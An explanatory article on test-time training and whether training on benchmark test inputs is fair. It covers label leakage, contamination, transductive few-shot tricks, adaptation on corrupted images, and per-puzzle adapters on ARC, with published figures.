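# Test-time training on benchmark items: the dispute over fairness and the rules benchmarks have adopted

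## What a model can learn from a test: answers, questions and worked examples

Test-time training (TTT) means updating some of a model's parameters after a test has begun, using material from the test. Critics say this is training on the test set, a well-known way to make a score worthless. Defenders answer that TTT doesn't use the hidden answers, and that some benchmarks are meant to measure learning during the test. Vakde, who trained a small model on grid puzzles, makes both arguments in the 2026 post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

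### Why benchmarks hold items back

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs the model on an example, measures the error with a formula called a loss, and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each such change is called a gradient step. Developers eventually stop training and freeze the weights. After that, every user gets the same weights, and asking the model questions doesn't change them.

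A low error on the training examples is weak evidence that a model will do well on new ones, because a large enough model can memorise what it trained on. So benchmark builders hold some examples back. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes the method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the models on the test part. As in an opinion poll, if the test items are a random sample of the work the model will be given later, and nobody used them to shape the model, the share it gets right estimates its accuracy on that work. A model with a true accuracy of 80% will score within about 2.5 points of 80 on a 1,000-item test in 95% of cases.

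Either condition can fail. The later work may come from a different source than the test, and then even a clean score misleads. The model may also come to depend on the test items. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues look for this second failure in over a hundred contests on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly checked their progress against the same held-out items.

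### Training during the test

Test-time training gives up the frozen weights on purpose. The name comes from Sun, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, who proposed to let the parameters depend on the test question but not on its unknown answer. The basic loop has five steps:

1. Copy the trained weights, $\theta_0$.
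2. Build a training problem, with its own loss, out of material from the test.
3. Take some gradient steps on that loss, which turns the copy into $\theta_j$.
4. Answer the test item with $\theta_j$.
5. Throw $\theta_j$ away and go back to $\theta_0$ for the next item.

Sun and colleagues did the second step without the answers by using self-supervision, a training task whose answers a program can generate. They rotated each test image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the model to predict the angle. The program sets the angle, so this training needs no label for what the image shows.

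Per-item adaptation resets the model after every test item. Joint adaptation drops the reset and trains on many or all of the test items together before answering. Sun and colleagues also ran an online version that falls between the two. It keeps the updated weights from one image to the next, so the hundredth prediction is influenced by the previous ninety-nine images but not by later ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) defines test-time training more narrowly, as training that sets up a potentially different learning problem for each test instance. It traces the idea to statistical methods of the 1970s that refitted a model to the nearest training examples for each new case.

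Test-time training updates the model's weights, unlike in-context learning, in which the model computes its answer from worked examples in the prompt and the weights stay at $\theta_0$. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods, first taking gradient steps on the examples and then putting the same examples in the prompt.

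### What the rules can permit

One notation covers all the cases. Test item $j$ has up to three parts:

- $S_j$, the demonstration pairs: solved examples supplied inside the item to show the rule, which the literature on few-shot learning calls the support set. Many benchmarks have none. An ARC puzzle has a handful.
- $x_j$, the test input: the question, which the model must have in order to answer.
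- $y_j$, the test label: the hidden correct answer, against which the organisers grade the prediction.

The model's answer is

$$\hat{y}_j = f(S_j, x_j; \theta_j),$$

where $\theta_j$ is whatever $\theta_0$ has become after training on $I_j$. The set $I_j$ is the permitted information: everything a rule lets the model learn from before it commits to its answer on item $j$. A benchmark that insists on frozen weights leaves $I_j$ empty for the purpose of updates. Every other rule is a statement about what may go into it.

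Training on the labels $y_j$ is the only option that nobody defends. A lookup table, the simplest possible learner, stores each question with its answer and returns that answer when the question comes up again. If it is trained on every pair $(x_j, y_j)$ in the test, it scores 100%, but it has learned nothing general and can't answer any question outside the table. Storing the inputs alone doesn't change its score. *Maybe we should train on our test set?*, a 2024 post from the Oxford research group OPIG that explains TTT with some enthusiasm, also draws the line at labels and calls adaptation that uses them "just cheating".

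Labels can also leak through the score. If a contest reports accuracy after every submission, an entrant can change one answer, resubmit, and see from the new score whether the change was right. On a yes/no question, this reveals the label $y_j$. Limits on resubmission slow the leak but don't stop it. Suppose an entrant submits 400 lists of coin-flip guesses for 4,000 hidden yes/no answers, keeps the lists that score above half, and takes their majority vote on each question. The vote will be right about 57% of the time on those 4,000 questions, but only 50% of the time on any others.

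A frozen model also receives the item's own input $x_j$ and its demonstration pairs $S_j$, if it has any. Per-item adaptation on $x_j$ and $S_j$ therefore adds no information that an ordinary prompt would lack, but it changes how the system uses that information and how much computing it spends. Training on the demonstration pairs looks worse than it is because they contain answers, but the organisers include those answers in the question and no one grades them.

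A benchmark's rules may let the information $I_j$ include the inputs $x_k$ of the other test items, or their demonstration pairs $S_k$. A frozen model that takes the questions one at a time has neither while it answers item $j$. The extra material doesn't always help. When Akyürek and colleagues trained one shared set of adjustments on the demonstration pairs of many tasks, instead of a separate set for each task, accuracy fell on ARC and rose on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. Each ARC puzzle follows its own rule, so training on one can interfere with solving another.

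In language modelling, the next stretch of text is the label $y_j$ until the model has predicted it, and then it becomes part of the input.

### Why questions without answers can help

Unlike most models, the lookup table treats each question as unrelated to the others, so it gains nothing from unlabeled inputs. For example, a program might read scanned forms and decide whether a box is ticked by how dark it is on a scale from 0 to 1. In its training data, ticked boxes measure about 0.7 and empty ones about 0.3, so it learned a cutoff of 0.5. The test forms went through a fainter scanner, and six of the boxes measure 0.41, 0.39, 0.42, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.07. The frozen program calls all six empty and gets three wrong. A program that can first look at all six inputs, without labels, finds two clusters with a wide gap between them, moves its cutoff to about 0.25, and gets all six right.

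The program in that example used both the general look of the test data and the ways the items resemble one another. It could have learned much less from the single reading 0.41. But this method can also cause errors. If every box in a batch is empty, a program that always looks for two clumps will mistake some smudges for ticks.

With a neural network the picture is less obvious, since the training task in step 2 of the loop (naming an angle, say) is not the task that counts. Sun and colleagues worked out when progress on one carries over to the other. Write $\ell_m$ for the loss on the main task and $\ell_s$ for the loss on the self-supervised one. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on $\ell_s$ changes the main loss by roughly

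$$-\eta\,\langle \nabla \ell_m, \nabla \ell_s \rangle.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their inner product is positive and the main loss falls. "Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts" proves a version of this for smooth convex losses. Across 75 test sets of corrupted images, it also reports a correlation of 0.93 between the agreement of the gradients and the benefit from standard TTT. Because $\nabla \ell_m$ depends on $y_j$, nobody can check the condition on a live test item, so the designer has to pick an auxiliary task in advance without knowing whether it will help.

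That work addressed shifts between training and test data, as in the faint scanner example. *Specialization after Generalization* (2025) argues that TTT can help even when both come from the same source. It holds that even very large models have too few parameters to represent every concept well at once, and that brief training at test time frees capacity for the few concepts the item requires.

Researchers had taken opposite sides, without much evidence, on whether training on the test items themselves helps more than training on similar data. RAFT, a benchmark for sorting texts into categories from 50 labelled examples, encouraged entrants to pretrain on the unlabelled test texts. Gururangan and colleagues, comparing results on film reviews, discounted a rival's higher score because the rival had trained word representations on the test set. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining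 on unlabeled test data* (Dubey, 2024) compared the two kinds of training on 25 text-classification tasks. For each task, Dubey drew a small labelled training set, a test set, and an extra batch of unlabelled texts as large as the test set. One copy of the language model (BERT or GPT-2) trained on the extra texts and another on the test texts with their labels removed. Both copies then trained on the same labelled set and took the same test.

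Training on the extra texts raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points over no such training, depending on the set-up. Using the test's own texts instead changed the average by between −0.4 and +0.5 points, with no consistent direction. In these tasks, then, the gain came from having text of the right kind, whether or not it came from the test. This supports treating the score as an honest estimate, but it does less to make comparisons between entrants fair, because someone who trains on the test texts still finishes a few points ahead of a rival who uses no unlabelled text. Dubey's test sets also held at most 500 texts, and a benchmark of hand-made puzzles may have no independent batch of the same kind to train on.

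### Induction and transduction

The tick-box program that waits for all six readings is an example of what the statistician Vladimir Vapnik called transduction. In Vapnik's distinction, which Gammerman and Vovk set out in *Hedging predictions in machine learning*, inductive learning derives a general rule from the known examples and then applies it to the new case, while transductive learning goes straight from the known examples to the new case. Vapnik advised seeking "the answer that you really need but not a more general one," as Hardt and Sun quote him in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models* (2023).

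A method is transductive if it uses the particular test inputs it must answer, often several at once, to form its predictions. Gammerman and Vovk concede that, for plain predictions, the distinction between transduction and induction is less clear when inputs are handled one at a time, because a procedure that can answer any single new case is already a kind of rule. According to *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024), the classical methods usually needed several test inputs to work well, whereas much test-time training needs only one. *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees* (2021) reports that the two settings differ little in statistical performance in ordinary supervised learning, so theory gives no strong reason to expect a large advantage from either.

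Under joint adaptation, a model's answer to a question can depend on the other questions in the batch, so the score applies to the model and that batch together. For example, a box with a reading of 0.41 counts as ticked among the faint scans above, but as empty in a batch with readings of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.72.

### Contamination

Test-time training is easy to confuse with contamination, the presence of test items, usually with their answers, in a model's earlier training data. Contamination happens during offline pretraining, meaning any training that developers finish before the system is submitted or given the test. The test's limits on time and computing don't apply to this training. Contamination is common, and it often happens by accident when developers copy large parts of the internet. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) collects audits, including one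 in which GPT-3's developers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks.

Training on benchmark questions with their answers can raise scores substantially. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean samples. The average was 53.3% with a slightly smaller training set that included three copies of all six benchmarks.

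Test inputs without answers help a model less. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on three versions of a corpus: clean, with the test texts added, and with the texts plus prompts and answers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the models scored 9.1, 9.8 and 11.5 out of 100, respectively. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the model trained with only the texts added scored higher than the one also given prompts and answers, 54.9% to 51.0%. But the clean model scored 48.3%, no better than chance, so it is hard to conclude much from that reversal.

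Contamination and per-item adaptation differ in timing and usually in content. A contaminated model has learned test material before the test, often without its developers' knowledge, and retains it, whereas a model under per-item adaptation trains on each item during the test, without the answer $y_j$, and does not retain it afterwards. Some published definitions of contamination do not make this distinction. *DCR* (2025) counts exposure to unlabelled test inputs as contamination, one level below exposure to inputs with labels. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also includes fresh items drawn from the same distribution as the test, which would cover training on a benchmark's official training split. A survey, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), describes training data that "improperly overlaps" with the test, which leaves the benchmark's rules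 to determine what is improper.

The Max Planck Institute essay treats the issue as unequal preparation, since a worse model may outscore a better one only because it was better prepared for the test. It proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before testing.

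## Image benchmarks: when test images inform one another

The argument over learning from test inputs began in image recognition, with two kinds of benchmark. Few-shot classification benchmarks test whether a system can learn new categories from a handful of labelled images. Corruption benchmarks test whether a system trained on clean photographs can recognise noisy or blurred ones. Most of the accuracies below come from small networks of 2018 to 2022 and are out of date. But one test image can still change the answer for another in the same ways, and researchers were designing new tests for these effects as late as November 2026.

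### Few-shot episodes

A few-shot benchmark consists of many small tests called episodes. In a common format, the organisers pick 5 categories that were absent from the training data and supply one labelled image of each. These 5 images are called the support set, or demonstration pairs. The system must then classify 15 more images per category, called queries, for a total of 75. It starts afresh with another 5 categories in the next episode, and its score is its average accuracy over many episodes. Mini-ImageNet, a popular source of episodes, has 100 categories with 600 small photographs each. Of these categories, 64 are for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing.

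The task is to learn from the five labelled support images, so nobody objects to taking gradient steps on them. MAML, for example, searches for starting weights from which a few gradient steps on a new support set produce a good classifier. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn, for which ARC later became a benchmark too. The dispute is about the 75 queries, which a system can classify one at a time or process all together first.

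### How batch normalisation passes information between queries

Many networks mixed the queries together through a standard component, batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature $x$ of an image:

$$z = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over a set of images, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in training. Usually $\mu$ and $\sigma$ also come from the training data, so an image is normalized the same way whatever other images are in the test batch. But a programmer can compute them from the test batch instead.

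Suppose a feature has the value 6 for one query. If the other four queries in the batch have the values 2, 4, 8 and 10, the mean is 6 and the query's normalized value is 0. If they have the values 1, 2, 3 and 3, the mean is 3 and the same query's normalized value is about 1.8. The later layers then receive a different number and may produce a different answer, even though no learned weight has changed and no label was used.

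In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) measured how sharing normalisation statistics among test images affects accuracy. They tested Reptile, their new and simpler relative of MAML, in two ways. In the first, the normalisation statistics came from the support images and a single query. In the second, the transductive one, the network classified all five queries at once, one per category, and they shared their statistics. On mini-ImageNet, sharing raised accuracy from 47.07% to 49.97% with one labelled image per category, and from 62.74% to 65.99% with five. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, it added between 0.5 and 2.3 percentage points in four set-ups.

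A difference of three points was enough to change which method scored higher. MAML's published results on the same two mini-ImageNet tests, 48.70% and 63.11%, used transduction. Reptile scored lower than MAML on both tests when it classified queries separately, and higher on both when it classified them together. With one labelled image, both gaps fall within MAML's margin of error of 1.84 points. Comparing Reptile's separate-query results with MAML's would have meant comparing results obtained under different conditions. *TaskNorm* (2020) found that transductive normalisation seemed crucial to MAML's reported performance, and noted that many later methods had copied it. The paper asks researchers to label transductive methods as such, but doesn't call for a ban. This is a modest demand and would have prevented the confusion.

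### How equal class sizes reveal labels

The standard episode is also unusual in having exactly 15 queries per category. A system that relies on this can work out some labels by elimination. In the extreme case, if it has correctly identified 74 of the 75 queries, the last one must belong to whichever category has only 14.

A less extreme case shows how the trick raises a score. Say two of the five categories are wolves and huskies, and the system gets the other three right. It labels 22 queries as wolves and 8 as huskies. There are actually 15 of each, and seven of the queries labeled as wolves are huskies, so it has 68 of 75 right, or 91%. If it uses the fact that the classes are equal in size, it can relabel the seven least wolf-like of those 22 as huskies. If its ranking is good, it now scores 100%. But if the episode had contained 22 wolves and 8 huskies, and the first answers had all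 been correct, the same adjustment would have lowered the score from 100% to 91%.

This complicates the usual defence of transduction, that it uses no test labels. The method in the example never reads an individual label, but it uses the number of labels of each kind, and the organisers could make those numbers equal only because they knew the answers. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues make this objection in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (2022), and show where two of the best methods of the time assumed equal numbers.

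PT-MAP fills in a table with one row per query and one column per category, in which each entry is the strength of a match. It then rescales the rows and columns until every column has the same total, so each category must receive a fifth of the queries. The other method, TIM, applies softer pressure. It rewards confident predictions for each query, but a system could satisfy that by confidently putting everything in one category. So TIM also rewards variety, measured by the entropy of $\hat{p}$, the average share of the queries that the system assigns to each of the $K$ categories:

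$$H(\hat{p}) = \log K - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}\,\|\,u)$$

The last term measures how far $\hat{p}$ is from $u$, the equal split. Rewarding entropy therefore penalises any departure from equal class proportions, even when the classes are actually unequal in size.

To remove the regularity, Veilleux and colleagues kept 75 queries per episode but drew each category's share from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions. With their settings, a category has 15 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. They ran 10,000 such episodes for each test. The table gives accuracies on mini-ImageNet with the same 18-layer network. SimpleShot classifies each query separately, so the balance of categories among the other queries doesn't significantly affect its accuracy.

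| Method | 1 labelled image: balanced | 1 labelled image: unbalanced | 5 labelled images: balanced | 5 labelled images: unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot (one query at a time) | about 63% | 63.0% | about 80% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 76.9% | 60.1% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | 71.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1% | 65.4% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

On the unbalanced episodes, PT-MAP went from almost 14 points ahead of SimpleShot to 3 points behind with one labelled image. With five, it finished 13 points behind. TIM did better than it might have because Veilleux and colleagues retuned the weight on its balancing term for these episodes. With its original settings, it lost up to 20 points.

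Still, balanced classes explain only part of transduction's advantage. With one labelled image, TIM and LaplacianShot kept a lead of 2 to 4 points over SimpleShot on unbalanced episodes. The same researchers proposed a version of TIM that tolerates unequal class sizes, and it reached 67.4% with one labelled image and 82.5% with five. So unlabelled queries help when labelled images are very scarce, though by much less than the balanced benchmark had suggested. Even the unbalanced episodes may slightly overstate how well these methods work in practice. *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets* (2022) points out that few-shot benchmarks also assume that the queries and the support set contain exactly the same categories, which a user with a folder of unsorted photographs couldn't count on.

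*Beyond Full-Context Accuracy* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) found the same effect. It used a benchmark in which a system receives 200 recordings of electrical brain activity (EEG) and must match each to one of 200 images. One of the study's six frozen models picked the right image 13.70% of the time when it treated each recording separately. The researchers then used the wolf-and-husky trick with one query per class. They required every recording to take a different image and chose the assignment with the highest total similarity, which raised the same model's accuracy to 34.10%.

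They then tested the same recordings in random groups of 25, 50, 100 and 150, while keeping all 200 images as possible answers. In a group of 25, the one-to-one rule can exclude at most 24 images for any recording, so it should help much less, and it did. For another of the models, accuracy with the rule fell from 40.15% with all 200 recordings to 22.02% with 25, barely above the 20.05% it scored without the rule. Across six models and four group sizes, the matching rule that did best on the full set was no longer the best in 17 of 24 cases. The order of the models also depended on the rule. A model called ATM beat one called UBP when recordings were matched separately, but lost to it under all six rules that used the group.

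### Corrupted images: alone, in a stream, or all at once

Corruption benchmarks are damaged copies of ordinary image test sets. CIFAR-10-C (small images in 10 classes) and ImageNet-C (1,000 classes) apply 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. Developers are supposed to train only on clean images.

These were the main benchmarks for the rotation method of Sun and colleagues. Their network has a shared trunk and two branches, one to identify the object and one to predict how far a program has rotated the image. It first learns both tasks on clean images. At test time, gradient steps on the rotation task update the trunk, which changes the features the object branch uses. In the single-image version, the network takes ten such steps on randomly cropped and flipped copies of one image, classifies it, and resets. In the streaming version,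 it takes one step per image and keeps the changes to the trunk.

Sun and colleagues also compared these with UDA-SS, an older method that trains on labelled clean images and the whole unlabelled test set before classifying any test images. The table shows their CIFAR-10-C results, averaged over the 15 kinds of image corruption at the highest severity. Here $x_j$ is the image to classify and $n$ is the size of the test set.

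| Method | Test images it can learn from before answering on $x_j$ | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed network, object task only | none | 34.6% |
| Fixed network, trained on both tasks | none | 33.3% |
| Single image, then reset | $x_j$ | 31.0% |
| Stream, weights kept | $x_1, \dots, x_j$ | 20.4% |
| Whole test set in advance (UDA-SS) | $x_1, \dots, x_n$ | 22.6% |

Most of the gain came from keeping the updated weights from one image to the next, and this is even clearer on ImageNet-C. Averaged over the same 15 kinds of damage, the fixed network trained on both tasks got 14.4% of images right, the single-image version 16.4%, and the streaming version 33.7%. For one kind of noise, the figures were 2.1%, 3.1% and 26.3%. The streaming version's accuracy was still rising near the end of the 50,000 images. Sun and colleagues remarked that, judging by the plots, it "behaves as if we were training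 on the test set", although it used no test labels.

The benchmark's layout helps the streaming version because each stream contains only one kind of damage at one severity. What the network learns about that damage from the first thousand images is useful for the next thousand. On a set of 1,109 video frames that don't share one kind of damage, the streaming version scored 64.3% and the single-image version 63.8%. That set is also much smaller, so the lack of shared damage may not be the only reason the gap is small.

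UDA-SS did worse than the streaming network on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, even though it had more test images to learn from. Sun and colleagues' explanation is that UDA-SS must find features that suit both clean and damaged images, while the streaming network can forget the clean ones.

### Tent: training a network to be confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, removed the need for a second task. Their method lowers the entropy of the network's own predictions:

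$$H(\hat{y}) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. A hesitant prediction such as (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has an entropy of about 1.03, and a confident one such as (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) about 0.39. Wang and colleagues had noticed that a network's confident predictions are more often correct, and that damage to the images makes its predictions less confident. So they pushed the network towards confidence and hoped that accuracy would follow.

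Minimising entropy on a single image would be pointless, because the network could reach zero entropy by putting all its probability on the class it already rated most likely. Tent therefore needs batches. It updates only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of the normalisation layers, which make up under 1% of the parameters and are shared by every image in the batch. It also computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the test batch. In Tent's online form, the gradient step comes after the network has made its predictions for a batch, so it affects only later batches, but the batch statistics affect the current predictions. In its offline form, the network updates on the whole test set before making its predictions in another pass through the images.

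On ImageNet-C, averaged over all five severities, Wang and colleagues report an error of 44.0% for online Tent and 42.3% for offline Tent. The best comparable method that relied on tougher training beforehand had an error of 50.2%. Replacing the normalisation statistics without any gradient steps gave 49.9%. On CIFAR-10-C at the worst severity, replacing the statistics alone cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and offline Tent cut it to 14.3%. About nine tenths of offline Tent's improvement therefore came from the same sharing of batch statistics that had caused the trouble in few-shot learning.

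To check whether the network had memorised something about the particular test images, Wang and colleagues adapted it on other images with the same kind of shift and then tested it on the usual ones. With equal numbers of images, the error changed by less than 0.1 points. This agrees with Dubey's result for text, that data of the right kind helps whether or not it comes from the test. But making a network more confident can make it less accurate. When a network trained on handwritten digits had to read photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

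### What happens when the stream is sorted

Both studies shuffled the test images first. Sun and colleagues did so to avoid "ordering artifacts", and Wang and colleagues gave every method the same shuffled order. Shuffling is fair to the methods, but it means a batch of 64 or 128 images nearly always contains a mixture of classes. Cameras don't produce such mixed batches; one in a car on a motorway, for example, records mostly other cars for an hour.

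Gong, Jeong and colleagues (*NOTE*, 2022) ran the same methods on streams in which images of one class tend to arrive together. For CIFAR-10-C, they used a random process that bunches the classes. ImageNet-C has too few images per class for that, so they sorted the stream. The errors below are for the worst severity, with an 18-layer network, so they don't match the earlier figures exactly.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, bunched | ImageNet-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted |
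|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| New batch statistics only | 21.6% | 73.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| Tent | 18.8% | 76.4% | 76.0% | 96.9% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% | 70.3% | 80.6% |

On CIFAR-10-C, Tent's error went from less than half that of the fixed network to almost twice as high, with the same images and labels. The second row suggests that this happened because batch normalisation subtracts whatever the images in a batch have in common. In a mixed batch, that is mainly the noise or fog, but in a batch of dogs it also includes the features that make them look like dogs.

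LAME, which adjusts the network's output probabilities but not its weights, showed the opposite pattern. It was slightly worse than no adaptation on the shuffled stream and 6 points better on the bunched one. So a researcher could make either Tent or LAME score higher than the other just by choosing the order of the stream.

NOTE, the method that Gong and colleagues proposed, scores nearly the same on CIFAR-10-C whether or not the test images are shuffled. It keeps a small memory of images sampled from the whole stream so far, and uses its own predicted labels to keep the classes in that memory roughly balanced. It then adapts to the memory instead of the latest batch, which has much the same effect as shuffling the images.

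Gong and colleagues also tested three streams in their recorded order, which avoids the objection that a sorted test set is as artificial as a shuffled one. Tent did worse than no adaptation on all three, a failure that users would meet and that shuffling had hidden. On video from a car with simulated rain, Tent had an error of 39.6%, compared with 12.3% for the fixed network. On two sets of readings from body sensors and phones, Tent was worse by 1.5 and 5.8 points.

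### Evaluation rules since 2025

Shuffled tests remain common. *Tempora* (2026), which compares nine adaptation methods under time limits, resets the methods between kinds of damage and shuffles the images within each kind. In another standard set-up, methods face one kind of damage after another with no reset. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, warns against treating scores from this set-up as a measure of a system's general ability to adapt, because the severity never changes and no unknown classes appear.

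Other researchers now vary the composition and order of the test data on purpose. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) tests models that classify images by matching them to written class names, and so need no labelled examples. It varies the number of classes in a batch, from as few as 1 to 4 up to all of them, and includes streams in which the classes arrive in bunches or one after another. Existing adaptation methods tended to do well under the conditions they were designed for and worse than the unadapted model elsewhere. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) adopts these tests. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision–Language Models* (2026) uses similar ones, reports results for separate batches and continuous streams as different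 settings, and gives every method the same batch order.

The order of test items still affects which method performs best in some comparisons. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) arranged the same clips in four ways, from random batches to batches of a single class. On one of its two benchmarks, its own method performed best under every arrangement. On the other, the competing method BATCLIP was slightly ahead on random batches but far behind on the other three arrangements.

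*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) goes further and runs an ImageNet-C stream in which 950 of the 1,000 classes never appear. It counts a run as collapsed if the network's error on clean images exceeds 95% afterwards, which exposes damage to the missing classes. It also tests a version of its method that receives the stream's true class proportions, but presents it only as an "oracle", a reference point that uses information no real entrant would have. The balanced few-shot episodes had given every entrant the same kind of information.

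*The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) adapts without batches, using images that arrive one at a time, but it carries what it has learned from one image to the next, so their order can still matter. Only a full reset after each image removes the influence of the others, and some contests enforce this separation by requiring entrants to process each sample alone. Resetting can greatly reduce the gain from adaptation. On ImageNet-C, the rotation method beat a fixed network by 19 points without resets, but by only 2 when it was reset after every image.

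## ARC puzzles: training on each puzzle's worked examples

On ARC, a benchmark of coloured grid puzzles, training on test items has raised some scores several times over, even though the model was reset after each one. The gain can be this large because every ARC puzzle includes solved examples, so a model can practise the rule that the puzzle tests.

### What an ARC puzzle contains

An ARC grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A puzzle, or task, supplies at least two demonstration pairs, typically three, each showing an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the output grids for one or more test inputs, whose correct outputs the organisers keep hidden. It has two attempts at each test input, and an attempt fails if even one cell is wrong. Liao and Gu (2025) give three examples of rules in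 *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*: shift every object one cell to the right; shrink a big object and give it the colour of some scattered dots; extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC (now ARC-AGI) in 2019, along with a definition of general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. A system may be good at a task only because its developers gave it a huge amount of practice, and a test of that one task can't separate practice from the ability to learn. So Chollet gave every puzzle a different rule. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of the tasks in advance. Solvers should need no prior knowledge beyond what children typically have by age four, such as the idea of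 an object and how to count. A set of 400 public training puzzles illustrates these basics.

A solver that can't know a puzzle's rule in advance has to learn it from the demonstration pairs. These pairs are the training data for a very small learning problem, and the score measures how well the solver learns from them. The solver can learn by reading the pairs in a prompt, writing a program that reproduces them, or changing its weights.

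For years, neural networks solved very few ARC puzzles. In the first contest, in 2020, no deep-learning entry scored above 1%, and GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) blame the networks' failure on the fact that they didn't adapt during the test. They argue that a frozen network relates a new situation to those in its training data, and a new ARC puzzle resembles none of them closely enough.

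### How to train on three examples

Akyürek and colleagues published the clearest account of how to adapt a language model to each puzzle. Before the test, they fine-tuned Llama models on artificially generated puzzles. The rest of the method runs during the test, separately for each puzzle.

**Leave one out.** Write the three demonstration pairs as $(a_1, b_1)$, $(a_2, b_2)$ and $(a_3, b_3)$. The program takes one pair out and treats it as the question, with the others as its worked examples:

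$$d_i = \big(\{(a_k, b_k)\}_{k \neq i},\; a_i,\; b_i\big)$$

In $d_3$, for instance, the model is given the first two pairs and the grid $a_3$, and must predict $b_3$. Three pairs make three such practice puzzles, all with known answers, and reordering the worked examples makes more.

**Augment.** The program then rotates, flips and recolours each practice puzzle, applying the same change to every grid in it. If the original rule was "move everything right", a quarter turn clockwise produces a puzzle whose grids all follow the rule "move everything down". Akyürek and colleagues capped the result at 250 practice puzzles.

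**Train an adapter.** Three examples are too few to retrain billions of weights safely, so they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each weight matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. If $B$ is 64 columns wide and $A$ is 64 rows high, together they have about half a million entries. Gradient steps change only $B$ and $A$. Each puzzle gets a new pair, so this is per-item adaptation.

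The adapted model solves many versions of the real test input, some rotated or flipped, and the program undoes the transformation in each answer. It keeps the three most frequent answers from each kind of transformation, then submits the two most frequent overall.

The model trains on the demonstration pairs $S_j$ and needs the test input $x_j$ only when it answers. Neither step uses the hidden output $y_j$.

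On 80 of the public evaluation puzzles, a model with 1 billion parameters solved about six times as many after this training as before. Akyürek and colleagues report a rise from 5% to 29%, though their other figures suggest that 29 is the number of puzzles solved, which would be 36%. The model solved 16 fewer puzzles without the rotated, flipped and recoloured copies, and 11 fewer when it trained on single pairs instead of practice puzzles. Training therefore helped much more when the program turned the three examples into practice at learning from examples.

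On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, the training raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 18.3% to 47.1%. Applying it to a model of the same size from another team, BARC, gave 53.0%. Combining this with BARC's system for writing programs that reproduce the demonstration pairs raised the score to 61.9%, close to the human average of 60.2%. These were strong results in 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the same puzzles.

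*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) reports an experiment that followed the same recipe, training a new adapter for each puzzle, but used wrong demonstration outputs in one version. In that version the gain disappeared and accuracy was 2%, although the model still practised on grids of the right form. The improvement therefore depended on the correct demonstration answers and is unlikely to have come merely from the model getting used to coloured grids.

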